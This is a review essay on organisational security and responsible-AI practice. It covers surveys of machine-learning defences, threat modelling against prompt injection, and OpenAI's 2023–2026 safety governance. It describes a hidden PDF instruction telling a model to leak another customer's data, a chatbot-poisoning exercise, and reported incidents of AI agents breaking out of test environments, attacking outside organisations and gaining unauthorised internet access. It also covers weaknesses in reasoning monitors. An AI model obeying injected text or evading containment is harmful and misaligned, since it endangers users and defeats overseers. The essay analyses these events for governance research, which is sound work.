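The researchers used a regression to see how the count varied with four factors at once. The factors have different scales, so a larger coefficient does not show a stronger influence.

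| Factor | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| AI maturity (how far the organisation's models had progressed towards long-term use) | 0.15 | 0.004 |
| Exposure (number of past circumventions) | 0.18 | 0.012 |
| Estimated risk of attack in the next 12 months | 0.20 | 0.013 |
| Number of employees | 0.01 | 0.87 |

There was no link with size, even though large companies can more easily afford specialists. In the interviews by Kumar and colleagues, only large or government organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem. But a large company may have a capable security department whose staff never speak to the machine learning team.

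The result for exposure is weak evidence that organisations defend their models after someone attacks them, because few respondents described such an attack. Twenty-four respondents said they had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems. When asked to describe the worst case, only five described something that the researchers classed as an attack on a model, three of them evasion and two poisoning. Six described data breaches, four described other ordinary security problems, such as intruders using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave too little detail to classify. Two of the three respondents who described evasion doubted that anyone had acted deliberately.

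In a more convincing poisoning case, a partner company's data labellers felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. An ordinary security department would probably not think of bored or frightened labellers as attackers.

Having defences could also lead organisations to report more exposure, because those with incident response and regular security tests are more likely to notice when someone has got round their systems. The survey cannot show whether the defences or the exposure came first. Similarly, working on a fail-safe plan could raise someone's estimate of risk by giving them reason to think about what could go wrong.

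A team with few defences may have decided sensibly, because some attacks may not be relevant to its system. When Grosse and colleagues asked why an attack was irrelevant, respondents often gave reasons specific to their systems. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders had no access to the training data. Others said that nobody outside the company could query their model, or that they replaced it so often that a stolen copy would soon be worthless. But respondents could be wrong about who had access, as the case of the data labellers shows.

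### Knowing about attacks and defending against them

Forty of the 139 respondents already knew about attacks on machine learning, and they rated all five real attacks in the questionnaire as more relevant than the other respondents did. The researchers also included an invented attack, in which altered training data deletes a model that does not yet exist. The two groups' ratings of this attack did not differ significantly, which suggests that the knowledgeable group was not simply inclined to call everything relevant.

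Part of the difference may come from how the researchers handled missing answers. Respondents could say that they did not know or did not understand the scenario, but the comparison includes all 139 people. The averages suggest that such answers counted as low ratings. If so, some people without prior knowledge may have seemed unconcerned when they were only confused.

The knowledgeable respondents also reported more defences at their organisations, an average of 3.45 compared with 2.72 for the others. This result does not appear in the paper's abstract. The main text gives a p-value of 0.0024, but the appendix gives 0.05. The test statistic in the appendix corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, so 0.0024 is probably a mistake. Since the researchers ran dozens of tests, a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence.

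Even a solid result would not show that expertise produces defences. The survey measured knowledge by asking whether the respondent had ever taken a lecture or an intensive course on the subject, but it counted defences across the whole organisation, and the respondent may have had no influence over them. A company that already takes attacks seriously may send its staff on courses or attract people who have taken them. An employee who has studied the subject is also more likely to know which defences her employer uses and to recognise them on a list.

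Respondents who already knew about the attacks rated them as more relevant, but did not give a significantly higher estimate of their own risk in the coming year. Those who gave higher estimates tended to have more defences. The survey therefore did not establish the first step in the most obvious explanation, which is that people who learn about attacks expect to suffer one and so put defences in place. However, a survey of this size could have missed a moderate difference in estimated risk.

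The regression also did not include knowledge, so we cannot tell whether knowledge would still matter among organisations with similar maturity, exposure and estimated risk. Grosse and colleagues compare knowledge and concern to the chicken and the egg, because knowing more may make people worry, but worried people also have a reason to learn more.

A 2026 survey by Kakkad and colleagues covered 12 professionals, some of whom were recruited at a conference in 2023. Education and work experience in security were both associated with more concern about attacks on models (p = 0.017 and p = 0.035). For machine learning, the p-values were 0.056 and 0.101, and the researchers concluded that a background in it was not correlated with concern. With only 12 people, one different answer could easily move a p-value across the 5% threshold, so the results give no good reason to think that the two backgrounds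 differ in how they relate to concern.

The researchers then tried teaching, using two exercises for 15 students, most of whom specialised in information security. In one, students had to send a bakery's chatbot misleading messages until it could no longer recognise orders for the shop's best-selling cookie. Afterwards, more students agreed that machine learning and security were connected. The study had no comparison group. It also measured concern and interest but did not count defences, and a change of opinion immediately after an exercise does not show that anyone will later protect a model.

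About two thirds of the professionals thought that security practices would mainly affect a model's accuracy. A team concerned about attacks might therefore still leave a defence out if its manager judges the model by its accuracy.

### Security specialists who use language models

If the main problem were that model builders know too little about security, security specialists should do much better with their own AI. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from the security operations centres of 17 organisations, conducted between January 2025 and April 2026. These centres watch an organisation's networks for attacks. All the interviewees had used large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and some of their centres had built tools on these models.

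Almost all interviewees brought up retrieval-augmented generation as a safeguard. In this method, a system looks up relevant documents, such as a record of the customer's network, and gives them to the model along with the question so that the model guesses less. Only one interviewee mentioned using it. Interviewees also proposed fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on their own data, but none had done it. Nearly all agreed that running models on the organisation's own computers would prevent leaks of customer data, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud services.

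The interview method partly explains these gaps. Thurner and colleagues asked people to draw an ideal workflow and then suggest protections for it. Because the system they drew did not exist yet, suggesting a safeguard does not show that they had neglected to install it. The contrast between hosting advice and cloud use is better evidence because the cloud services were already in use.

Interviewees also gave practical reasons for not fine-tuning models. Their centres lacked suitable training data, and one manager said they lacked machine learning expertise too. An engineer who used language models daily said, "I'm not really sure what they do in the background". The interviewees had the opposite problem to the statistician in Mink and colleagues' title, because they knew a great deal about attackers but too little about models.

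Pressure was easier to find in these interviews than in the older studies, and it favoured using language models. Many interviewees felt that competition left them no choice. One engineer called the pressure to adopt "immense" and said there was "no turning back now". Thurner and colleagues worry that organisations will adopt language models before adequate safeguards are in place. The interviews make this plausible but don't measure how often it happens, especially as people who volunteer to discuss language models may be keener on them than their colleagues are.

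Employees did not always follow internal rules either. A chief information security officer said that employees emailed data to their private accounts to paste it into ChatGPT. Most interviewees favoured having a person check a model's output, but a few admitted they did not always do this.

Most of these safeguards protect against errors, leaks and excessive trust, and would do less against a deliberate attack on the model. The researchers had left attacks off their list of risks to discuss, but interviewees kept raising them. One worked on a red team, which attacks its own organisation's systems to test them, and had found a badly configured AI assistant that revealed every employee's salary. Another interviewee asked for plans for responding to attacks on language models.

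### Threat modelling at a small firm

A small German firm gave researchers a system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports for them, using language models for much of the work. The system would be fairly easy to attack through prompt injection, in which a model treats text that it should only process as an instruction. For example, an attacker could hide a sentence in a PDF telling the model to include another customer's data in the report. An ordinary virus scanner would find nothing, because the file contains no malware.

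In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three published threat assessment methods on this system. For each method, they drew a diagram of how data moved between the system's parts and used the method's list of threats to look for weak points. They then compared the results with a list of ten common risks for applications built on language models. Nine of the ten risks applied to the firm.

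Two of the methods found four of the nine risks, including prompt injection. The remaining method, AIaaS, found three and missed prompt injection. None of the methods found the risks from outside suppliers, even though the firm relied on a model from a cloud provider. All three also missed the danger of giving a model too much freedom to act.

Seven members of the firm's development team read a report on the results and rated the methods. They named prompt injection among the most valuable discoveries. One called it "a real eye-opener" and said of data leaks through the cloud service that "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". But they rated AIaaS higher than one of the methods that had found prompt injection, even for revealing threats they would otherwise have missed. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues think AIaaS may have scored higher partly because its descriptions were more detailed.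 So a team's opinion of a method is a poor guide to how much the method finds.

The team liked ThreatFinderAI best. It was the only method with a software tool, which draws on public catalogues of attacks, including MITRE ATLAS. Such a tool could give a small firm some of the knowledge it would otherwise need a specialist for. But the researchers did the analysis in this study, and the developers only read about it. The study is evidence of what the developers thought of the methods, but it does not show that they adopted one or made the product safer.

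When asked what would make them use such a method, the developers named templates, a short training session, clear ownership and a connection to their ticket system. One said the connection to tickets alone "would make a huge difference". Ordinary security work in the field studies had also depended on tickets.

### Expertise, pressure and norms in machine learning teams

Of the three drivers, expertise gets by far the most attention in this research, but mostly as individual knowledge. In their surveys, Grosse and colleagues asked about courses, and Kakkad and colleagues asked about education and jobs. Neither group asked whether respondents could consult a specialist at work, the factor most strongly linked to security checks among Android developers. Kumar and colleagues came closest by interviewing a security person and a model builder at each organisation, but they did not measure how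 often the two talked or whether this was linked to better defences.

The evidence of stakeholder pressure comes only from what people chose to mention. The security staff described competition, and some of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues named communicating risks as a challenge, and one mentioned "convincing stakeholders of the risks". Exposure and estimated risk can't substitute for this evidence because they concern attackers, not what managers or customers demand. A team that expects an attack may still have a manager who wants the model released quickly.

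None of these studies measured collaboration norms. One manager of a security operations centre predicted that people would skip the review of a model's output once because it was easier, then "skip it again and again" until nobody noticed. This describes well how a norm might decay, but it was one person's forecast, and nobody observed a team to see whether colleagues objected. A future study could ask machine learning teams whom they can consult about attacks, what their managers reward and what happens when someone skips a check, and then have an outsider test their models.

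## Responsible AI staff in technology companies

A machine learning system can do harm even when nobody is attacking it and every part works as intended. Companies employ responsible AI staff to find and reduce such harms. These staff test whether a model works equally well for different groups of people, advise product teams, write internal guidelines and sometimes review a product before launch. Some are engineers, while others trained in law, philosophy or social science.

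*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from American healthcare in which a model helped decide which patients should get extra care. The model used patients' past healthcare costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients had much lower costs than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it. A test of how accurately the model predicted costs could have missed the problem.

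### Harms without an agreed standard

Responsible AI staff often deal with people who accept all the facts and still disagree about whether anything is wrong. By contrast, a security expert who finds a private key on a public server may have to explain the danger, but colleagues who understand it will usually agree that it is a fault.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to a bank for loans, and 60 in the first group would repay but only 40 in the second. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 60 from the first group and 40 from the second. To approve 50 from each, the bank would have to reject ten people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to ten in the second who would not. If one colleague objects to unequal approval rates and another objects to treating people with the same prospects differently, better engineering cannot settle their disagreement.

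In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), an interviewee described recommending tools that compare a model's performance across demographic groups. Engineers responded by asking, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Such questions often had no clear answer, and the law often doesn't settle them either. Many interviewees envied the more formal checks that security and privacy teams have, although developers often find ways round those too.

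### Volunteers and persuaders

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, report interviews from late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. The researchers found interviewees through recommendations and left out anyone whose job was purely research. Fourteen of the 26 worked on responsible AI alone instead of in a team, and 11 volunteered to do it on top of their official jobs.

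Most interviewees described employers that acted only when the press or regulators forced them to. Some took advantage of this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

By the time of Ali and colleagues' study, more companies had official responsible AI teams. The researchers contacted over 150 people and interviewed 25. Of these, 21 had worked on responsible AI and four on machine learning more generally. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022, but they did not watch product teams at work. Many people declined an interview because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the study may have missed some of the worst disputes.

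The interviewees generally found product teams friendly and willing to help. But the interviewees had no authority to require anything, so much of their job was persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. Another found out who had the most influence on a team and made sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. A third had to message engineers often enough to get the work done but not so often that she annoyed them.

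Persuasion gives uneven results. Staff worked closely with the teams that cared and sometimes gave up on those that did not, so the products that most need scrutiny may get the least. A director at one large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and small teams could not audit everything. He was probably right about the workload, but he also said that ethical problems rarely came up, even though academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

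Some product managers may not know that there is anyone to consult about responsible AI. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but the finding resembles app developers' lack of access to security experts.

Ali and colleagues call the general pattern decoupling, meaning that a company's policies, daily practices and results do not match. For example, a company may publish principles that do not change anyone's work, or have staff complete a fairness report for every model even though no manager reads the reports.

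### Concerns that threaten the business

Software engineers are often harder to replace than ethics staff, but they can also struggle to get their concerns resolved. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people who had worked on software and interviewed 21 of them about their ethical concerns. The most common concerns involved military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance. Participants chose to take part because they had such concerns, so the study cannot measure how common these concerns are among software workers in general.

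The outcome of a concern depended partly on how much of the business it called into question. One engineer noticed a problem in safety simulations for construction cranes. After several high-profile crane accidents, the company welcomed the warning, investigated and traced the problem to a data entry error. Another engineer worked for a payday lender and objected to payday lending itself. He saw no point in raising this, because "you're actually asking to shut down the business."

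Telling a product team that fairness will improve its product therefore makes sense when a model fails some of its users, since fixing it may win customers, but not when the product harms people by working well. One of the engineers had to build a model to find customers who were likely to take on debts they could not sustain, and a more accurate model would have increased the harm.

Widder and colleagues found that money worries, immigration status, workplace culture and company incentives all limited what people could do. They cite an earlier study of fairness checklists by Madaio and colleagues, which found that some AI practitioners argued less strongly for fairness because they feared for their careers.

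These studies describe the industry between 2019 and 2022. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reported on a 2024 survey of 421 developers, analysed by researchers in Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. The concerns evidently persist, but we cannot tell from regret alone whether these developers had objected and been overruled, kept quiet, or noticed the problem only after launch.

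### How an identified harm stays unfixed

Suppose a reviewer finds that a company's speech recognition model makes errors twice as often for people with one regional accent as for everyone else. The interviews suggest that launch targets, performance reviews and reorganisations could determine whether anyone fixes the problem.

Executives set the launch date, partly to beat investors' expectations, and the product manager decides how to spend the time and money available until then. Teams often consult responsible AI staff only after training the model. If a speech model works poorly for people with a particular accent, for example, the team then has to collect and label more recordings, retrain the model and test it again, which would delay the launch. Before training, it would only have needed to collect more recordings. One interviewee said that nobody was hostile when she raised such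 problems, but teams told her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

Late consultation may still be common. Kroll and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kallina and others, which found that American AI companies usually involved outsiders late in development, focused that involvement on commercially useful concerns and rarely included people who would be affected by a product without using it.

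The product manager's performance review makes a delay even less attractive. Companies judge teams by a few main figures, such as revenue or monthly users. If few customers have the accent, fixing the model will hardly change these figures, while a missed launch will be obvious. The reviewer has a similar problem. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or customers lost, and volunteers struggled to fit it into their performance evaluations at all.

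A reviewer may have to prove that a harm will cost the company more than the delay needed to address it. Ali and colleagues interviewed a doctoral student who had interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong there, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to producing it, so the company carried on as before.

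*Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) criticises this reliance on numbers for giving too little weight to the experience of the people affected. A caller whom the system repeatedly misunderstands may know more about the harm than a chart of monthly users can show. But the reviewer in this example might never have noticed the problem without comparing error rates. Relying on numbers prevents fixes when managers won't act without a precise financial cost.

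The team may launch the product and promise to fix the accent problem in the next version. If the company then reorganises, the manager who made the promise may move to another team, and the reviewer has to start again with a successor who has new targets and no record of the agreement. The intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier projects had tried. Frequent reorganisation, which is meant to help companies adapt quickly, is particularly damaging for staff who depend on personal relationships because they have no formal authority.

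The reviewer could take the problem to senior management, at some personal risk. One interviewee, who had started the AI ethics work at his company, left because he expected to one day find a serious problem close to a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Others said that colleagues from marginalised groups often felt most obliged to speak up and had the most to lose. When such a person leaves, the company may lose the only employee who remembers the fault.

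These steps come from different people's accounts, and neither group of researchers followed a single harm from discovery to decision. The interviews make the sequence credible but cannot show how often it happens. Most were with responsible AI staff, who may not know all of a product manager's reasons for refusing a change.

### Sponsors, required reviews and standing processes

A sponsor in senior management can change what a product manager gains from fixing a problem. In a few of the organisations that Rakova and colleagues studied, internal campaigners had persuaded leaders to make responsible AI a company-wide priority, which sometimes made it easier to get money and staff. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed had been told early on that everything would change if the chief executive made fairness one of the company's main targets. But a sponsor can leave the company or change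 roles in a reorganisation.

A required review depends less on any one person. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment for every product at the start of development. If the assessment identified a sensitive use, a committee had to review and approve the product. This lets specialists concentrate on the riskiest products, which partly answers the director's objection that a small team cannot audit everything. In the accent example, an early assessment might have revealed the gap while there was still time to collect recordings.

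The interviewees who had such a review process mostly liked it. Ali and colleagues did not compare these companies' products with others, so it is unclear whether the reviews prevented harm. Companies can also ignore a review's advice. The researchers cite a survey by Costanza-Chock and others in which 80% of people who audited algorithms said they had made recommendations that their clients or employers did not implement.

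Rakova and colleagues discussed the problem of authority at a workshop with 13 small groups of people interested in responsible AI. Several groups wanted staff, oversight committees and board members to be able to veto a system without being overruled by other interests. They also recognised that the parts of such an arrangement depend on each other. For example, employees may not use a right to object unless the company protects them from retaliation.

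Standing processes can keep a company working on a problem after the people who found it have moved on. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees had review boards, a route for taking problems to management, or procedures that held teams to their commitments. With such a procedure, the new manager would take on the promise to fix the speech model along with the product. These arrangements were still uncommon in 2019, and formal processes did not always help. Some companies rewarded complicated technical solutions even when simple ones would do, which made it harder to justify work on responsible AI.

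Checklists are a weaker kind of process. Ali and colleagues' interviewees doubted that a checklist would fix much on its own, but thought it could lead to a longer conversation with an expert. *Power and Play* (2024) raises the concern that checklists and toolkits may make any criticism outside their scope seem illegitimate. The researchers had three corporate teams and one activist team play a game designed to start a broader discussion of AI ethics. A checklist could easily include a question about error rates for different accents, but is much less likely to include one about whether the company should be in payday lending.

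Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted regulation because fines would get executives' attention and legal standards would give product teams a target. Some worried that uniform rules could backfire, for instance by making every platform collect demographic information about its users. Without that information, however, a company may be unable to check whether its model treats groups differently.

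### Lack of time as a cause of harm

When a product causes harm, investigators may blame the model or its training data and never mention that the reviewer had no time to examine them. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, show how a company could include a reviewer's lack of time in its safety analysis. They adapted System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method engineers use for systems such as nuclear power plants. STPA covers the people and organisations that control a system as well as its technical parts.

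The researchers applied it to a model that warns doctors of infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and a tool that generates images from text. The table shows one chain of causes from the image tool.

| Step | What the analyst records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Something people value and could lose | The company's reputation |
| Hazard | A condition that could lead to the loss | The training data contains harmful content |
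| Unsafe control action | A decision that someone makes wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all | The responsible AI team sets the filtering requirements too late |
| Loss scenario | A reason this could happen | The team has too many review requests at once |

In this scenario, the product team goes ahead with default or outdated filters, which let harmful content into the training data. Elsewhere in the analysis, a reviewer does not have time to examine the data before launch. Because the method treats lack of time as a cause, a company can respond with a safety requirement, such as barring anyone from processing the data until the filtering requirements are ready. It could also hire more reviewers, whereas retraining the model would not fix the lack of time.

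The analysis found 22 potentially unsafe actions in preparing the data, many of them involving poor coordination between the responsible AI team and the product team. It found another 16 in combining the image model with its filters. The researchers worked out these possibilities from interviews, a workshop and published information, and did not observe them causing harm at a company. Another analyst might have drawn up a different list.

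The method also takes time, which these teams lack. After gathering the information, the lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the three stages of the image tool. Rismani and colleagues accept that a company has to value safety and pay for it before it will adopt such a method.

### Culture and the power to stop

Companies that want to give safety more weight often talk about building a safety culture. Kroll and colleagues, one of whom also worked on Ali and colleagues' study, examined past disasters and concluded that culture makes safety actions possible but does not guarantee them. A good culture may allow a junior pilot to override a senior one in an emergency, but whether the override holds depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a disaster.

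Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly that launching in temperatures below the rockets' design limits increased the risk of failure. Pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department found that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds. The bank then changed the assumptions in its risk model, and collapsed about two and a half years later. An AI company could similarly lower the pass mark after a model fails a test.

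Kroll and colleagues also doubt that appointing an official critic would solve the problem. They cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect if the others saw the disagreement as a formality. A critic needs independence, information, protection and some influence over the decision.

After a disaster, investigators search the organisation's records for ignored warnings. Organisations that ignored similar warnings and were lucky get much less attention, so studies of disasters cannot establish how much a lack of authority raises the risk, though they do show that people can identify and report a danger without preventing it.

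Kroll and colleagues' most practical example is the error budget, an amount of failure that a technology company agrees in advance to tolerate. Engineers who keep large online services running often use one. If a service has to be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has been down that long, the team may have to delay new features. Executives can usually still overrule the engineers, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review afterwards.

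Before training its model, the company in the accent example could similarly commit not to launch if the error rate for any accent exceeds 1.5 times the average. It would first have to choose the kind of threshold that engineers kept asking responsible AI staff for. It would also need a reason to keep its commitment. Executives have an interest in respecting the error budget because the company loses money and customers when a service goes down. But a model may mostly harm people who were never customers, in which case Kroll and colleagues think regulators or other outsiders may have to push executives to make the commitment.

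## OpenAI from GPT-4o to the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Safety researchers at frontier labs need computing power because they usually test ideas by training or running models. Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got the promised share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

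An error budget is hard to ignore because everyone can check the number each month. OpenAI, by contrast, had not said how much computing power the team would get in any one year, so executives could refuse a request in a busy quarter without clearly breaking their promise.

Jan Leike, who jointly led the team, resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his accusation that safety culture had come second to products. Leike spoke on the record and had first-hand knowledge of the team's resources, so he is a better source than Fortune's unnamed ones. But he had also lost an argument over those resources, and he joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI disbanded the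 team the same month.

The day after Leike left, it emerged that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice, which dated from at least 2019. The silence of people who left before the change is therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied.

### Less time for tests

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. One of the paper's unnamed sources said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had not cut corners, but that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

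According to OpenAI's own account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries had access to various versions of GPT-4o for several months before its release. Both accounts can be true, because the outsiders tested unfinished versions and the rushed week came at the end. But a good result for a version from March is only limited evidence about the version that customers get in May.

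The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. This is a reasonable answer for tests that have already been designed, since a computer can repeat in a day what used to take a team weeks. But automation doesn't give testers time to follow up unexpected results.

The same month, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, had left the post weeks earlier to become an intern on a healthcare project. OpenAI had moved his predecessor to other work the previous July, and announced neither change publicly. A spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, had taken over all safety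 governance under a chair with a one-year term. Spreading specialists among teams can bring them closer to the people they need to influence, as with the security expert on the American software team. It can also leave nobody responsible for the work as a whole, as happened in the group that Poller and colleagues followed.

On the day of that report, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to use, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

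The specialists therefore had a formal role in the process but no veto. That alone isn't damning, since few companies would give a safety committee the final say on everything. How much it matters depends largely on how often leaders reject the specialists' advice and whether they face any consequences for doing so.

### The warnings before July 2026

In June 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration wanted OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with customers approved one at a time.

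Pressure inside OpenAI seems to have favoured fast testing. According to a New York Times article that DT Next republished around the end of September, two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and other organisations without being told to.

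Reporters saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns, so it would be hard to argue that nobody warned the executives. But the claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the employees, who stayed anonymous because they weren't authorised to speak. They may not have known about every measure the company took. The article disclosed that the newspaper is also suing OpenAI over copyright.

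Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company was committed to safety, took any reports or concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He said it had slowed some AI development, was strengthening security in research and testing, and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. This is a weak reply to the central allegation because it does not make clear what the executives told the two employees or why.

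There is some evidence, besides the breach itself, that the employees had warned about the right weakness. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the system on the incident that had led it to expand that system, so the result probably overstates how well the monitoring works. It still suggests that better monitoring would have given staff a chance to intervene.

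Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, so at least one person with authority was a security specialist. The article does not name the executives who answered the emails. If Stuckey was one of them, the case is more about a senior expert who had to meet a launch date himself than about managers overruling experts.

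Outsiders who reported faults had mixed experiences. In July, researchers at Hacktron, a security company, showed OpenAI that they could break into its systems, and Stuckey called the lengths they had gone to "pretty sad". He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security, reported a bug that could expose a user's private chats. Patrick Wardle, who works there, said the report stalled in OpenAI's official reporting scheme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded well. Responsible AI staff have described relying on personal relationships in much the same way.

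### August: a pause and a rule about alerts

On 18 August the company announced what it had changed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the changes: the attack on Hugging Face, and preliminary evidence from OpenAI's own work that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while researchers did smaller ones and looked for more evidence that the models would behave as intended. OpenAI also said it now required stronger evidence of this throughout training.

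Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI first stopped its research clusters from running advanced models in any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored code execution in a more restricted form and assessed each job before letting it resume. A significant number of jobs were still waiting in mid-August.

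OpenAI had previously monitored high-risk internal uses and the most advanced training runs. It now extended this monitoring to more work in which models use tools, including all such training and testing for models at least as capable as Sol, one of its existing models. After 7 August, when OpenAI decided that Astra might be at the Critical level, it required monitoring for any use of Astra with tools. The monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered, and this extra computing power could otherwise have gone to research or customers.

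OpenAI also set a rule for responding to alerts. If an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff from the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

Under the new rule, work stops unless somebody can explain the alert, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue. Earlier, the two employees had to persuade executives that slower tests were worth a possible delay. At XTech, a developer who thought a warning was false could type the override and carry on.

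Outsiders have little means of checking whether OpenAI's staff follow the rule when a launch is near. The company's admission that the changes had caused "significant costs and delays" is some evidence that they were more than cosmetic, since cosmetic measures, like the pop-ups that many app developers added for the GDPR, are usually cheap.

Three weeks later, OpenAI's chief scientist described the opposing pressures in an essay, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that confidence in safety had to constrain the scaling of AI systems, and that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because it believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier. He thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was that people would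 need them to defend against other AI, but he warned against letting that become "an excuse for recklessness".

Pachocki also acknowledged a weakness in the company's main monitoring method, which uses software to read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. OpenAI's evaluations showed that this method was becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. A measure that the company adopted at considerable cost may therefore protect it less with each new model.

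### September: a second pause and a withheld model

On 20 September a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. According to Business Today, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the company's later account, reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

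The incident is mixed evidence on whether the August changes made the company's work safer. The changes did not keep the model contained, but people noticed the breach within minutes, which they had not done in July. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found other cases of unauthorised internet access that had gone undetected. A 15-minute response to one breach is weak evidence that the monitoring works if nobody knows how many others it missed.

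On 28 September OpenAI said it was delaying the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

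Persistence is an awkward fault to find before a launch because customers want it. An agent that keeps trying when blocked will finish more of their work, but it will also be more likely to get around deliberate restrictions. A product manager could plausibly have argued that the model was better than its predecessor, and on many ordinary measures it may have been.

The Wall Street Journal reported the delay before OpenAI announced it, so the company may have made the decision earlier and announced it only once the news was out. The timing of the announcement, a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, therefore does not show that OpenAI withheld the model to look responsible.

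The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that an activity's risks are acceptable, like those that nuclear plant operators prepare. For a training run, the case might claim that the model cannot reach outside systems, explain which barriers prevent it and include the results of attempts to break through them. Someone who disagrees can then dispute a specific step in the argument.

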